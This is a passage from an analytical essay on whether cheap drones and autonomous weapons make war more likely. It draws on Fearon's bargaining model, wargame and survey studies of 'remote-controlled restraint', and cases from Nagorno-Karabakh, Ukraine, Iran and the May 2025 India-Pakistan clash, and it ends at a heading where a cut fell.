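Besides public support, a government weighs whether the other side will make concessions, and an opponent has a reason to make them when the government can fight with fewer losses. The political scientist James Fearon built the standard model of this bargaining. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that war is destructive, so two states would both do better if they agreed in advance on the outcome they expect and skipped the fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents that agreement.

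Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. A's losses from war are equivalent to a share a of the territory, and B's to a share b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both prefer peace if a peaceful division gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

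Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war (p), and fighting would cost each side 0.15 of the territory's value (a and b). Both sides then prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the territory to war. If A already holds half, it can't credibly threaten war, because war is worth only 0.45 to it. If drones cut A's cost to 0.05, war is worth 0.55 to A, more than the half it holds, so the threat becomes credible.

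War is still avoidable. B would rather concede up to 0.75 than fight, so a settlement that gives A 0.55 or slightly more suits both. A then gains territory without fighting because force has become cheaper. Sterbenz and Trager similarly argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that where autonomous weapons lower the cost of conflict, states can make some threats credible with cheap signals. A weak neighbour may find losing territory this way as unwelcome as an attack, but it changes the terms of peace without starting a war.

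In Fearon's account, wars between rational states have two main causes. One is that a state cannot commit to keeping a deal once it grows stronger. The other is that each side has private information about its own strength and will to fight, and a reason to bluff about them.

The effect of cheaper weapons on this second cause can be calculated. Let B make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B does not know A's cost a, only that it lies somewhere between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. (Fearon's own version reverses the roles: A makes the demand and B's cost is hidden.)

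Let d be the amount by which B's offer falls short of p, so that A would receive p − d. A fights if war is worth more to it than the offer, which happens when a is smaller than d. The probability of that is d/C. If A accepts, B keeps 1 − p + d. If A fights, B can expect 1 − p − b. B's average result is therefore:

1 − p + d(1 − d/C) − b(d/C)

A meaner offer leaves B with more if A accepts, but makes war more likely. The expression rises with d as long as 1 − (2d + b)/C is positive, so it peaks at d = (C − b)/2. Dividing this by C gives the probability of war:

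(1 − b/C)/2, when C is greater than b

When C is no greater than b, a mean offer never pays. B then offers the full p, and A accepts whatever its cost.

Here are four cases, with p still at 0.6:

| Change | C | b | B's offer to A | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Both halved | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Only b halved | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 37.5% |
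| Only C halved | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0% |

If new weapons halve the costs of war for both sides, the risk of war stays at 25 per cent. If they lower costs only for B, which sets the terms, B demands more and war becomes more likely. If they lower costs only for A, and B knows it, B makes a better offer and the risk disappears. Lower costs alone do not make war more likely, because a side facing an opponent more willing to fight can adjust its demands. In Fearon's version too, an aggressor that sets the terms demands more and runs a greater risk of war as its own costs fall.

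The effect of lower costs also depends on whether the other side knows about them. Suppose A's costs have halved but B hasn't noticed and still offers 0.50. A now fights whenever its cost is below 0.1, which is half the time, so the risk of war doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. If B had known, the risk would have fallen to zero.

The zero in the table also assumes that drones reduce both A's cost and B's uncertainty about that cost, because halving C does both. In practice, drones may not do both. Suppose A's cost has a visible part, such as expected crew losses, worth 0.1, and a hidden part between 0 and 0.4. With b at 0.2, the same calculation gives a 12.5 per cent risk of war. If drones remove the visible part but not the hidden part, the risk doubles to 25 per cent. So the moral-hazard argument can hold between rational states, provided the savings are certain and each side still has to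 guess how determined the other is.

Lower costs of war also leave less room for error about who would win. If A rates its chances of winning higher than B rates them, the bargaining range shrinks, and it vanishes once the two estimates differ by more than a + b, the combined costs of war. When each side's cost is 0.15, they can disagree by up to 0.3 and still find a deal. When each side's cost is 0.05, a disagreement of more than 0.1 rules out a deal.

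Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor that bears the burden of its own wars. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, though he considers such cases very important in practice. Kaag and Kreps worry about those leaders. If war harms a leader mainly through voters' anger over casualties, drones may greatly reduce that harm even when they do little to reduce the harm to the country as a whole.

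### How three wars began

People most often cite Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh, which began on 27 September 2020, as the case of drones lowering the threshold for war. Ethnic Armenian forces had held the region and the districts around it since the early 1990s. Drones bought from Turkey and Israel helped Azerbaijan destroy those forces' tanks, artillery and air defences, and in 44 days it recovered most of the territory it had lost. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, cites the war as an example of drones giving a state more options while limiting its political exposure. The political scientist Jason Lyall has suggested that cheap drones used alongside ordinary forces give states a reason to break a stalemate.

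But Azerbaijan, a country of some 10 million people, lost about 2,900 soldiers in the offensive, and its infantry had to take the decisive town of Shusha on foot. Drones probably did more to raise Azerbaijan's chance of winning than to reduce its losses. RAND's dissertation lists better prospects of success as one of three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely, along with lower economic costs and larger political gains from fighting.

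A higher chance of winning need not cause a war either, if the other side recognises it and concedes. Armenia had seen the drones but seems not to have grasped how far the balance had shifted. Fearon describes a similar failure before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who knew how much his army had improved, thought the odds were even. Japan could not prove its strength without losing the advantage of secrecy. New weapons often create this problem because their effect is hard to demonstrate before a war.

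Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 hardly fits the cheap-force argument. Russia sent well over 100,000 soldiers across the border in tanks, trucks and helicopters. It had few attack drones, and it accepted a high risk to its own troops. The most likely explanation is a mistake about p, Russia's chance of winning. The Kremlin expected a quick victory, and most Western analysts also thought Russia would win. Suppose Russia put its chances at 0.95, Ukraine put Russia's chances at 0.6, and each side expected war to cost it 0.15 of the value of what was in dispute. Russia would then demand at least 0.80 of that value, and Ukraine would concede no more than 0.75. In this illustrative example, no deal would satisfy both sides, so overconfidence could start a war that damages both. Russia may also have feared that Ukraine would become harder to defeat as its ties with the West grew,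 which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 fits the argument better. Both have elected governments and far stronger air forces than Iran, and they attacked from the air without a ground invasion. They had already bombed Iran in June 2025 without losing a crewed aircraft, which may have led them to expect few losses in another war. But crewed aircraft flew many of the strikes in both campaigns. Distance and control of the air kept the attackers safe, and states had those advantages before they had AI. Software helped find targets during the war, but that does little to explain why the war started.

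Public opinion doesn't explain the decision well either. In Schneider and Macdonald's 2015 survey, nuclear sites in Iran were among the targets Americans were least willing to bomb with any kind of aircraft, although those who would bomb them showed the strongest preference for drones.

Across the three wars, readiness to attack did not increase with the number of drones, and the attacker with the fewest launched the largest invasion. In 2020 and 2022, beliefs about who would win seem to have mattered more than the prospect of a war without casualties.

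### When the opponent can hit back

A state can keep its pilots safe and still suffer heavy losses, because a strong opponent will attack its cities, refineries and troops. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar, argues that drones can let a state do disproportionate harm to its target while losing little itself. That describes American strikes on militants better than war between two armed states. Zegart also expects opponents to develop countermeasures, according to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*.

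The model can account for this objection because a stands for every cost of war to A. In the first example, A holds half the territory and war would cost it 0.15. If soldiers' lives made up a third of that cost, replacing every soldier with machines would reduce it to 0.10, and war would be worth exactly what A already has. If B then used its own drones to do a further 0.10 of damage, A's cost would rise to 0.20, above the original 0.15.

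The war in Ukraine is close to this second situation, since drones cause most of the casualties on both sides. A government considering such a war today would have good reason to expect heavy losses, partly because of cheap drones. Consistent with this, Americans in the 2015 survey were most reluctant to strike China, a strong opponent, and the option of using drones did not change that.

The objection is much weaker for small uses of force. A state that sends a single drone across a border does not expect a full-scale war in return, so the main risk of sending a crewed aircraft instead may be losing the crew. In the territorial-dispute survey, that risk made a difference of about ten points among Americans. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent, but that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into larger wars.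 If so, drones lower the threshold for incidents much more than for invasion.

### Do cheap drones make wars last longer?

Cheap drones may matter more after a war has begun than at its start. Kaag and Kreps warn that drones could sustain long wars that falling public support would otherwise end. Some theorists expect many wars to end only when both sides are near exhaustion. If they are right, a weapon that delays exhaustion would also make those wars longer.

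Like Ukraine's commanders, Russia's military wants machines to spare its soldiers. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* describes a military that wants robots to replace soldiers and expects them to reduce its losses and its dependence on manpower. Drones can also keep up hope of winning. If Gelpi and colleagues are right that expectations of success matter most to support for a war, nightly strikes on enemy refineries may sustain that support even when the front barely moves.

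Drones do not lengthen every war, however. In Nagorno-Karabakh one side had a large advantage in drones, and the war ended in six weeks. In Ukraine both sides have huge numbers of them, and the war is in its fifth year. Drones may shorten a war when one side has far more of them, but prolong it when both sides have many, because advancing then becomes deadly for either army. Two wars are too few to establish this, and the war in Ukraine has continued for other reasons too, such as Western aid and the distance between the two governments' demands.

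Drones reduce the number of people an army needs for each attack, but they don't make the war bearable for soldiers within their range, and enemy drones kill many of them. Being able to keep fighting has also let Ukraine survive as a state. Without cheap drones, the war might have ended sooner, quite possibly in a Russian victory.

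## How states retaliate when the loss is a machine

Cheap drones make governments more willing to send aircraft into contested areas, and rivals shoot many of them down. Whether a shootdown escalates depends largely on how the government that lost the drone responds. Lin-Greenberg expects a milder response than if the aircraft had been crewed, and calls this "remote-controlled restraint."

Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons why states retaliate less when they lose a machine than when they lose soldiers. The first is calculation, since states retaliate partly to stop the next attack, by weakening the rival's forces or frightening its leaders, and they tend to match the response to the harm, which is small when the loss is a machine. The second is anger, because when soldiers die, officials and voters want to punish someone, and angry people accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

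Governments can keep quiet about a lost drone because there is no body or prisoner to explain. In the Cold War, the United States generally refused to admit losing drones over communist countries, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage. But when North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force.

### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

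Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in the autumn of 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. A normal wargame gives everyone the same script, so nobody can tell which detail drove the decisions (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). He instead ran seven games in parallel and changed one detail between them.

Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional US ally, is in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

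All three MC-12 teams proposed a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless, the chance that those three would be the MC-12 teams is 1 in 35. Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

All four drone teams responded. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighters to escort later drones. A third put forces on higher alert and flew the mission again, and the last staged a show of force. Two of the MC-12 teams chose to bomb Katunian military facilities. The other planned to attack any troops who interfered with recovering the bodies.

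The players' comments support part of the theory. Every MC-12 team wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and no drone team did. Players joked about the Predator, while an army colonel on an MC-12 team said "the gloves are off". Lin-Greenberg had expected the drone teams to worry less about looking weak, but most of them worried about it a good deal. They thought that ignoring the attack would invite another, perhaps on a crewed aircraft. They held back because they had milder ways to show resolve, so their restraint might not last if those failed.

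The MC-12 teams also held back. One spent much of its half-hour arguing. An air force cyber officer wanted to move forces into position and strike only if Katunia carried on, while an army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers. The team settled on hitting a single launcher with an aircraft flying in Dakastani airspace.

### What larger surveys found

Because there were few games, Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US officers, who on average chose milder responses when the lost aircraft was a drone. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) reports in full an earlier version with 78 officers, including how their answers divided. In that version, a rival shoots down either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 in international airspace. The officers could choose to do nothing, protest, impose sanctions, stage a show of force or bomb the missile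 site.

| What the officers read | Officers | Chose a show of force | Chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lost | 19 | 16% | 21% |
| U-2 lost, pilot rescued | 19 | 21% | 32% |
| U-2 lost, pilot captured | 19 | 42% | 26% |
| U-2 lost, pilot killed | 21 | 24% | 57% |

Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers treat the loss of a crewed aircraft differently from the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survives. For airstrikes, this rests on very few people, since four officers chose one after losing a drone and six after a pilot was rescued. The survey of 1,609 members of the American public provides stronger evidence. Across its versions with a weak and a strong enemy, about 8 per cent wanted an airstrike after the loss of a drone, 16 per cent after a pilot was rescued and 27 per cent after a pilot died.

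In the officers' survey, a fifth of those who read about the drone would have bombed the missile site, which no wargame team proposed. The officers picked an answer alone from a list, with no colleagues to talk them out of it. Commanders tend to show restraint after losing a drone, but some would not.

Lin-Greenberg notes several limits of his wargames. Players know that nobody will really die, which may make them bolder than they would be in a crisis. The enemy was scripted and could not strike back. Military officers may care less about public opinion than the politicians who make the final decision. He also expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down, especially when a state has few of them.

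All the players were on the American side, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would react. In a CNAS survey, 23 per cent of Americans approved of shooting down the next enemy aircraft after losing a drone over disputed territory, and 64 per cent approved after losing a crewed aircraft. Indians were far more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone, and the difference between their responses to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes over Kashmir may explain this. If so, restraint may be weakest between hostile neighbours, where it matters most.

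Restraint can also encourage attacks, because a commander who expects no retaliation has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg asked officers how they would respond to an armed aircraft that approached a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. About 51 per cent said they would shoot it down if it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, compared with 10 per cent if it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet. Several officers gave the jet's pilot the benefit of the doubt, and one thought the radio might be broken.

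### Shootdowns outside the laboratory

Two incidents in 2015 allow a rough comparison of how Russia responded to losing a drone and a crewed jet. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed across its border from Syria. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to stop its tourists from visiting Turkey.

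Both incidents involved the same rival and the same border, but Moscow may have reacted strongly in November partly because Turkey had now fired twice. Even then, it attacked Turkey's allies in Syria and not Turkey itself, so the pilot's death did not lead to war between the two states.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone that had cost $130 million. President Donald Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyber attack. Trump also wrote on Twitter that he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, because the deaths he expected would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The case supports Lin-Greenberg, since the absence of a crew mattered greatly to Trump's decision. It also shows that losing a drone can bring a government within minutes of bombing another country.

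A February 2018 clash between Israel and Iran's forces in Syria escalated further. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and sent jets to attack the base that controlled it. Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets. The pilot survived, but Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University, who reviewed Lin-Greenberg's book. Restraint over drones did not prevent escalation here, because Israel responded to a drone with crewed aircraft and then retaliated when one was shot down.

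### New rungs on the ladder

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg claims that drones add rungs to Kahn's escalation ladder. A state that once had to choose between a diplomatic protest and sending pilots can now send a drone. He gives three reasons why the confrontation should stay limited. Drones gather intelligence that can correct dangerous misjudgements, drone attacks offend the target's honour less than other attacks, and leaders retaliate less when they lose a drone.

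In 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. The incident wrecked a summit between President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. He also warns that the low cost of drones creates a moral hazard, and he does not claim that they prevent war.

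A drone is less dangerous than the bomber a government might otherwise have sent. But if the government would otherwise have only protested, sending a drone escalates the conflict and makes the next escalation a smaller step. The wargames keep the mission the same and change only the aircraft, so their results apply only to the first case.

### Drones between India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with drones on a large scale for the first time in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed:

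- Early on 7 May India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, using cruise missiles, glide bombs, artillery and drones. Pakistan shot down some Indian jets, perhaps as many as four, over Indian territory.
- That night Pakistan sent drones against Indian military sites, and officially denied it. The next morning India sent drones against Pakistani air defences and said it had knocked out a radar in Lahore.
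- Both sides did much the same the following night, on a somewhat larger scale.
- On the night of 9 May Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan. A ceasefire, which the United States helped to arrange, began on 10 May.

India opened this crisis with cruise missiles, so the two nights of drone attacks that followed were a step down in firepower, and both sides seem to have reacted to them fairly calmly. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* places drones in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which is routine in Kashmir, and missiles. Pakistan claimed to have shot down dozens of Indian drones, and India said it had stopped most of Pakistan's. Neither government appears to have retaliated for the drones it lost, which fits remote-controlled restraint.

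India and Pakistan did retaliate for what the other side's drones attacked. India described its strike on 8 May as a reply in the same domain and at the same intensity. Pakistanis who believed their government's denial of the raids on Indian cities saw an unprovoked attack, and even those who didn't could see that India had answered raids on smaller cities by hitting Lahore and Karachi, the two largest in Pakistan. Each radar that India destroyed left Pakistan more exposed to the Indian air force. Brookings warns that a state may read attacks on its radars as preparation for something bigger.

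The Stimson Center thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May, after India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough. Drones gave them a way to continue that looked tolerable, and two nights later both countries were firing missiles. Without drones, Pakistan might have stopped, or it might have fired its missiles on 8 May. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research and commentary group, takes the darker view in *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*, calling the use of drones a qualitative escalation. The order of events supports that view, though one crisis can't settle the question.

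### Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia

Ukraine's long-range campaign is even harder to reconcile with the theory, because Ukraine had almost no other way to carry out the strikes its drones make. It could not have sent crewed bombers a thousand kilometres into Russia and expected them back. For much of the war, its Western suppliers also barred it from firing their missiles deep into Russian territory. Drones built in Ukraine avoided both obstacles.

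Ukraine's campaign of strikes on Russia has grown step by step. In May, *A Game of Drones* (Winner, 2026) noted that Ukraine was repeatedly attacking Moscow for the first time. In July a strike halted the refinery in Tyumen, 2,000 kilometres from the border, according to *Ukrainian drones attack oil refinery in Russia’s Tyumen* (Meduza, 2026), which also links the campaign to several waves of fuel shortages across Russia. By 24 November Ukrainian drones had attacked 15 refineries that month (Zoria, 2026, *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November*). On 3 December Ukraine's General Staff announced a strike on one of Russia's largest refineries, in Tatarstan, which can process more than 16 million tonnes of oil a year (Rannou, 2026, *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*).

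Estimates of the damage come mostly from the Ukrainian side. Zoria puts Russian refining at about half of capacity in mid-November. Ukraine's military intelligence says that 15 of Russia's 38 main refineries are out of action and that output has fallen by 55 per cent since January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing*. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports attacks on plants with around 60 per cent of capacity, a higher figure because a plant can keep working after an attack. If even the lowest of these estimates is roughly right, Ukraine has used drones to do damage that once required a fleet of heavy bombers.

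Russia has not responded to Ukraine's very damaging campaign with nuclear weapons or open attacks on the countries that arm Ukraine, though its drones keep entering NATO airspace. This apparent restraint is hard to judge because Russia was already bombarding Ukraine's cities and power stations before the campaign grew, so it had few conventional steps left to take against Ukraine. Nobody can tell whether a particular Russian raid is retaliation for a strike on a refinery or would have happened anyway.

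The gradual growth of Ukraine's refinery strikes probably matters more than the absence of pilots. A single raid in 2022 that shut down half of Russia's refining would plainly have crossed a threshold in Schelling's sense. Ukraine reached that point over many months, and each raid looked much like the one before. In this war, the new steps on the escalation ladder have led upwards, but so far not to war between Russia and NATO. Ukraine's strikes on Russian nuclear bombers, also with drones, came closer to such a war than any attack on a refinery.

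### More incidents, each less dangerous

Drones may make confrontations more frequent but milder. Whether the overall risk of war rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose two rivals have 4 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. If drones bring 40 incidents a year, each with a 1 per cent chance, the yearly risk of war rises from about 19 to 33 per cent, assuming the incidents are independent.

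| | Incidents a year | Chance of war in each | Expected wars a year | Chance of at least one war in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Drones | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Drones at break-even | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |

Each drone incident is a fifth as likely to start a war, but there are ten times as many incidents, so the expected number of wars doubles. To keep that number unchanged, the chance of war in each incident would have to fall to a tenth of its old level, or 0.5 per cent. In general, drones make war less likely only if the chance of war in each incident falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises.

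Alnajar's main criticism of *The Remote Revolution* is that Lin-Greenberg never calculates total violence, which could rise if conflicts became milder but more frequent. The book's systematic case studies, of the United States and Israel, also end in May 2022, before most of Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities.

The surveys give a rough estimate of how much less likely retaliation is when the loss is a drone. Officers were 2.7 times as likely to choose an airstrike after a pilot's death as after the loss of a drone, and Americans in the CNAS survey were 2.8 times as likely to escalate. If the risk of war from each incident fell by the same factor, drones would make war more likely overall if they made incidents more than about three times as frequent.

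That may be too pessimistic, because a war usually takes several rounds of retaliation. If three rounds are needed and each is a third as likely when only machines are lost, the risk that an incident leads to war falls 27-fold, enough to outweigh a tenfold rise in incidents. But this holds only while nobody dies, and in May 2025 people died on the first day.

Drones are also more likely to be shot down, which changes the risk of each flight. If the officers' answers are treated as probabilities, a drone has a 51 per cent chance of being shot down, and its owner then has a 21 per cent chance of ordering an airstrike, for a combined chance of 11 per cent. A crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of being shot down and, if the pilot dies, a 57 per cent chance of an airstrike in response, or 6 per cent combined. On these figures, a drone flight is more likely to lead to an airstrike. In the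 CNAS figures for the American public, the crewed flight is more likely to lead to escalation. There, 72 per cent would shoot down a drone and 45 per cent a crewed aircraft, but the chance of a shootdown followed by escalation is 17 per cent for the drone and 29 per cent for the crewed aircraft.

These products are crude because they combine answers to different scenarios from small samples, and they rely on survey opinions rather than actual orders. They disagree because Lin-Greenberg's officers were five times as willing to fire on a drone as on a jet, while the CNAS respondents were only 1.6 times as willing. The balance therefore depends heavily on how readily the other side shoots, which researchers have studied much less than retaliation.

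The response to one incident also depends on earlier ones, although the table treats incidents as independent. Rivals may get used to losing drones and react less each time, or they may lose patience.

### When the drone kills, or chooses its target

In the wargames and the shootdown surveys, the drone was unarmed, a person flew it remotely, and it hurt nobody. Most drones in a war like the one in Ukraine carry explosives. When a drone kills a state's people, the absence of a pilot on board gives that state no obvious reason for restraint. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Within a week, the United States had bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

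Remote-controlled restraint mainly explains how a state reacts to losing a drone it sent, and much less about how the target state reacts to the attack. Lin-Greenberg argues that a drone attack offends the victim less than other attacks, but his strongest experiments concern the loss of an aircraft.

There is even less evidence about drones that choose their own targets, and Lin-Greenberg lists greater autonomy among the open questions. Losing such a drone should provoke no more anger than losing a Predator, but the response to a killing by one is harder to predict. The victim's government might accept that the software made a mistake and settle for an apology and compensation. It might instead decide that releasing a weapon nobody could call back was reckless, and punish that more severely than a pilot's error.

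The Dakastan game could test this with one change to the script. After a Katunian drone kills four Americans at a base, some teams would read that a pilot chose the building, and others that software did. The surveys suggest the deaths would matter more than how the drone chose its target. If so, most teams would propose strikes in either version.

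## Automatic reactions and machine error

In most of the clashes described so far, a government learned that it had lost an aircraft and then chose its response. If both sides let software respond, several rounds of attack and reply could take place before any official hears of the first attack.

Weapons that could take part in such an exchange have existed for decades. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Patriot air defence system, the Aegis system on American warships and loitering munitions such as the Harpy (drones that circle until they find a target) can all select and attack targets on their own under defined conditions. So can Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from incoming missiles. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), uses Phalanx to explain the appeal of such weapons.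 As attacks get faster, people become too slow to react, and requiring a person to approve each shot becomes a liability.

### Seven minutes on a border

Suppose two neighbours, West and East, have massed troops along their border but are not at war. Both have set standing self-defence rules for some of their weapons.

| Time | Event | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | Jamming pushes an unarmed East reconnaissance drone off course. It is 2 km from the border and flies towards it at 120 km/h. | Accident |
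| 02:15:00 | The drone crosses. West's air defence software takes it for an attack drone, switches on a tracking radar and launches an interceptor. | West's rule: stop attack drones at the border |
| 02:16:00 | The interceptor destroys the drone. | |
| 02:16:05 | An East loitering munition 10 km away turns towards the radar at 180 km/h. | East's rule: attack any radar that guides fire at East aircraft |
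| 02:19:25 | The munition hits the radar vehicle and kills three West soldiers. | |
| 02:19:40 | West's artillery fires rockets at the ground station that had been sending signals to the munition. | West's rule: reply at once to attacks on crews |
| 02:20:40 | The rockets kill four East soldiers. | |

Seven people are dead less than seven minutes after the drone went astray, and neither government ordered any of it. The general on each side might get a first report at 02:25, and ministers might be awake by 02:40. East's ministers would hear, accurately, that West shot down an unarmed drone and then killed four soldiers. West's ministers would hear, also accurately, that an East drone crossed the border and that East then killed three soldiers.

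The software's only mistake was classifying the reconnaissance drone as an attack drone. Everything after that followed rules that a careful officer might have approved, because each rule looks defensive to the side that wrote it. Testing West's system alone would not have revealed the problem, which comes from how its rules interact with East's.

A change in military posture could have the same effect as a shot. If West's system had moved missile launchers out of their shelters after the crossing, East's intelligence software could have flagged the movement as preparation for an attack and raised East's alert level.

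The loitering munition took 200 seconds to reach the radar, so an East officer who was watching could still have called it off if the link worked. But the jamming that started the incident might also have cut the link, and the officer would have had little information to act on. Even a working remote-control link sharply limits what operators can perceive, as Breaking Defense (2024) noted in its account of an exercise on a South China Sea crisis with large uncrewed forces on both sides.

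No known clash between two states has followed this course. The closest incident, in the 2003 Iraq war, involved only American forces. A US jet fired on the radar of a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

### The flash crash comparison

Writers on autonomous weapons often compare such a chain reaction to the "flash crash" on the US stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced the crash to nervous trading that day and one very large sale, in which a fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which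 raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

As in the border scenario, each program followed a sensible rule, and the damage came from the rules reinforcing one another. Mako warned in Small Wars Journal that the same could happen on a battlefield if one side fielded swarms that attack without approval and its rivals felt compelled to automate their own defences.

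The comparison with the crash fails because two hostile armies have no neutral body that can stop them both, and a rocket strike can't be undone. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. The stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Other differences make automatic reactions less dangerous on the battlefield than in financial markets. A trade takes a fraction of a second, whereas a drone flying at 180 km/h needs more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometres. That gives people time to stop an exchange between drones, provided somebody is watching and has the authority to do so. Weapons also run out, and launchers take time to reload. A market program can react to every other program through the price, but a drone usually detects only what is near it. Cyber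 attacks and missile defence leave people much less time to step in, so the comparison with markets fits them better.

### Pressure to strike first

Fast weapons could also make people more likely to start a war on purpose, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills*, published in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2019. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same work, names two features of autonomous weapons that are central to the analysis: they may speed up operations, and they may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that fears losing before it can respond has a reason to attack first.

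Suppose that peace is worth 100 to a government, a war in which it strikes first is worth 40, and a war in which the enemy strikes first is worth 20. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, waiting is worth 100(1 − p) + 20p, or 100 − 80p. That is less than 40 only if p is above 75 per cent, so the government strikes first only when it is fairly sure that the enemy is about to attack.

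Suppose a government values peace at 100 and striking first at 40, and fast weapons make the enemy's first strike so damaging that being hit first is worth 0. If the probability of an enemy attack is p, waiting is worth 100 − 100p, so attacking is the better choice once p passes 60 per cent. If fast weapons also raise the value of striking first from 40 to 60, that threshold drops to 40 per cent. The government could then attack even if it thought peace more likely than not. Its opponent can do the same calculation, and each has reason to fear the other more because the other is afraid.

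The belief that war is moving faster is enough to produce this effect, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) stresses that this perception matters more than the real speed of war. Time pressure also makes leaders more likely to rely on the quick, intuitive judgement that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 thinking. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) argues that once fighting runs faster than politics, leaders have too little time to exchange signals or weigh a diplomatic way out.

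The best experimental evidence gives this fear little support. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games that randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, the CSIS report on the games, found that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally combined several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, regardless of that level. However, the games varied how far the rival had adopted AI in general. A government that believed a swarm could destroy its air force within an hour might behave differently.

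### RAND's wargame

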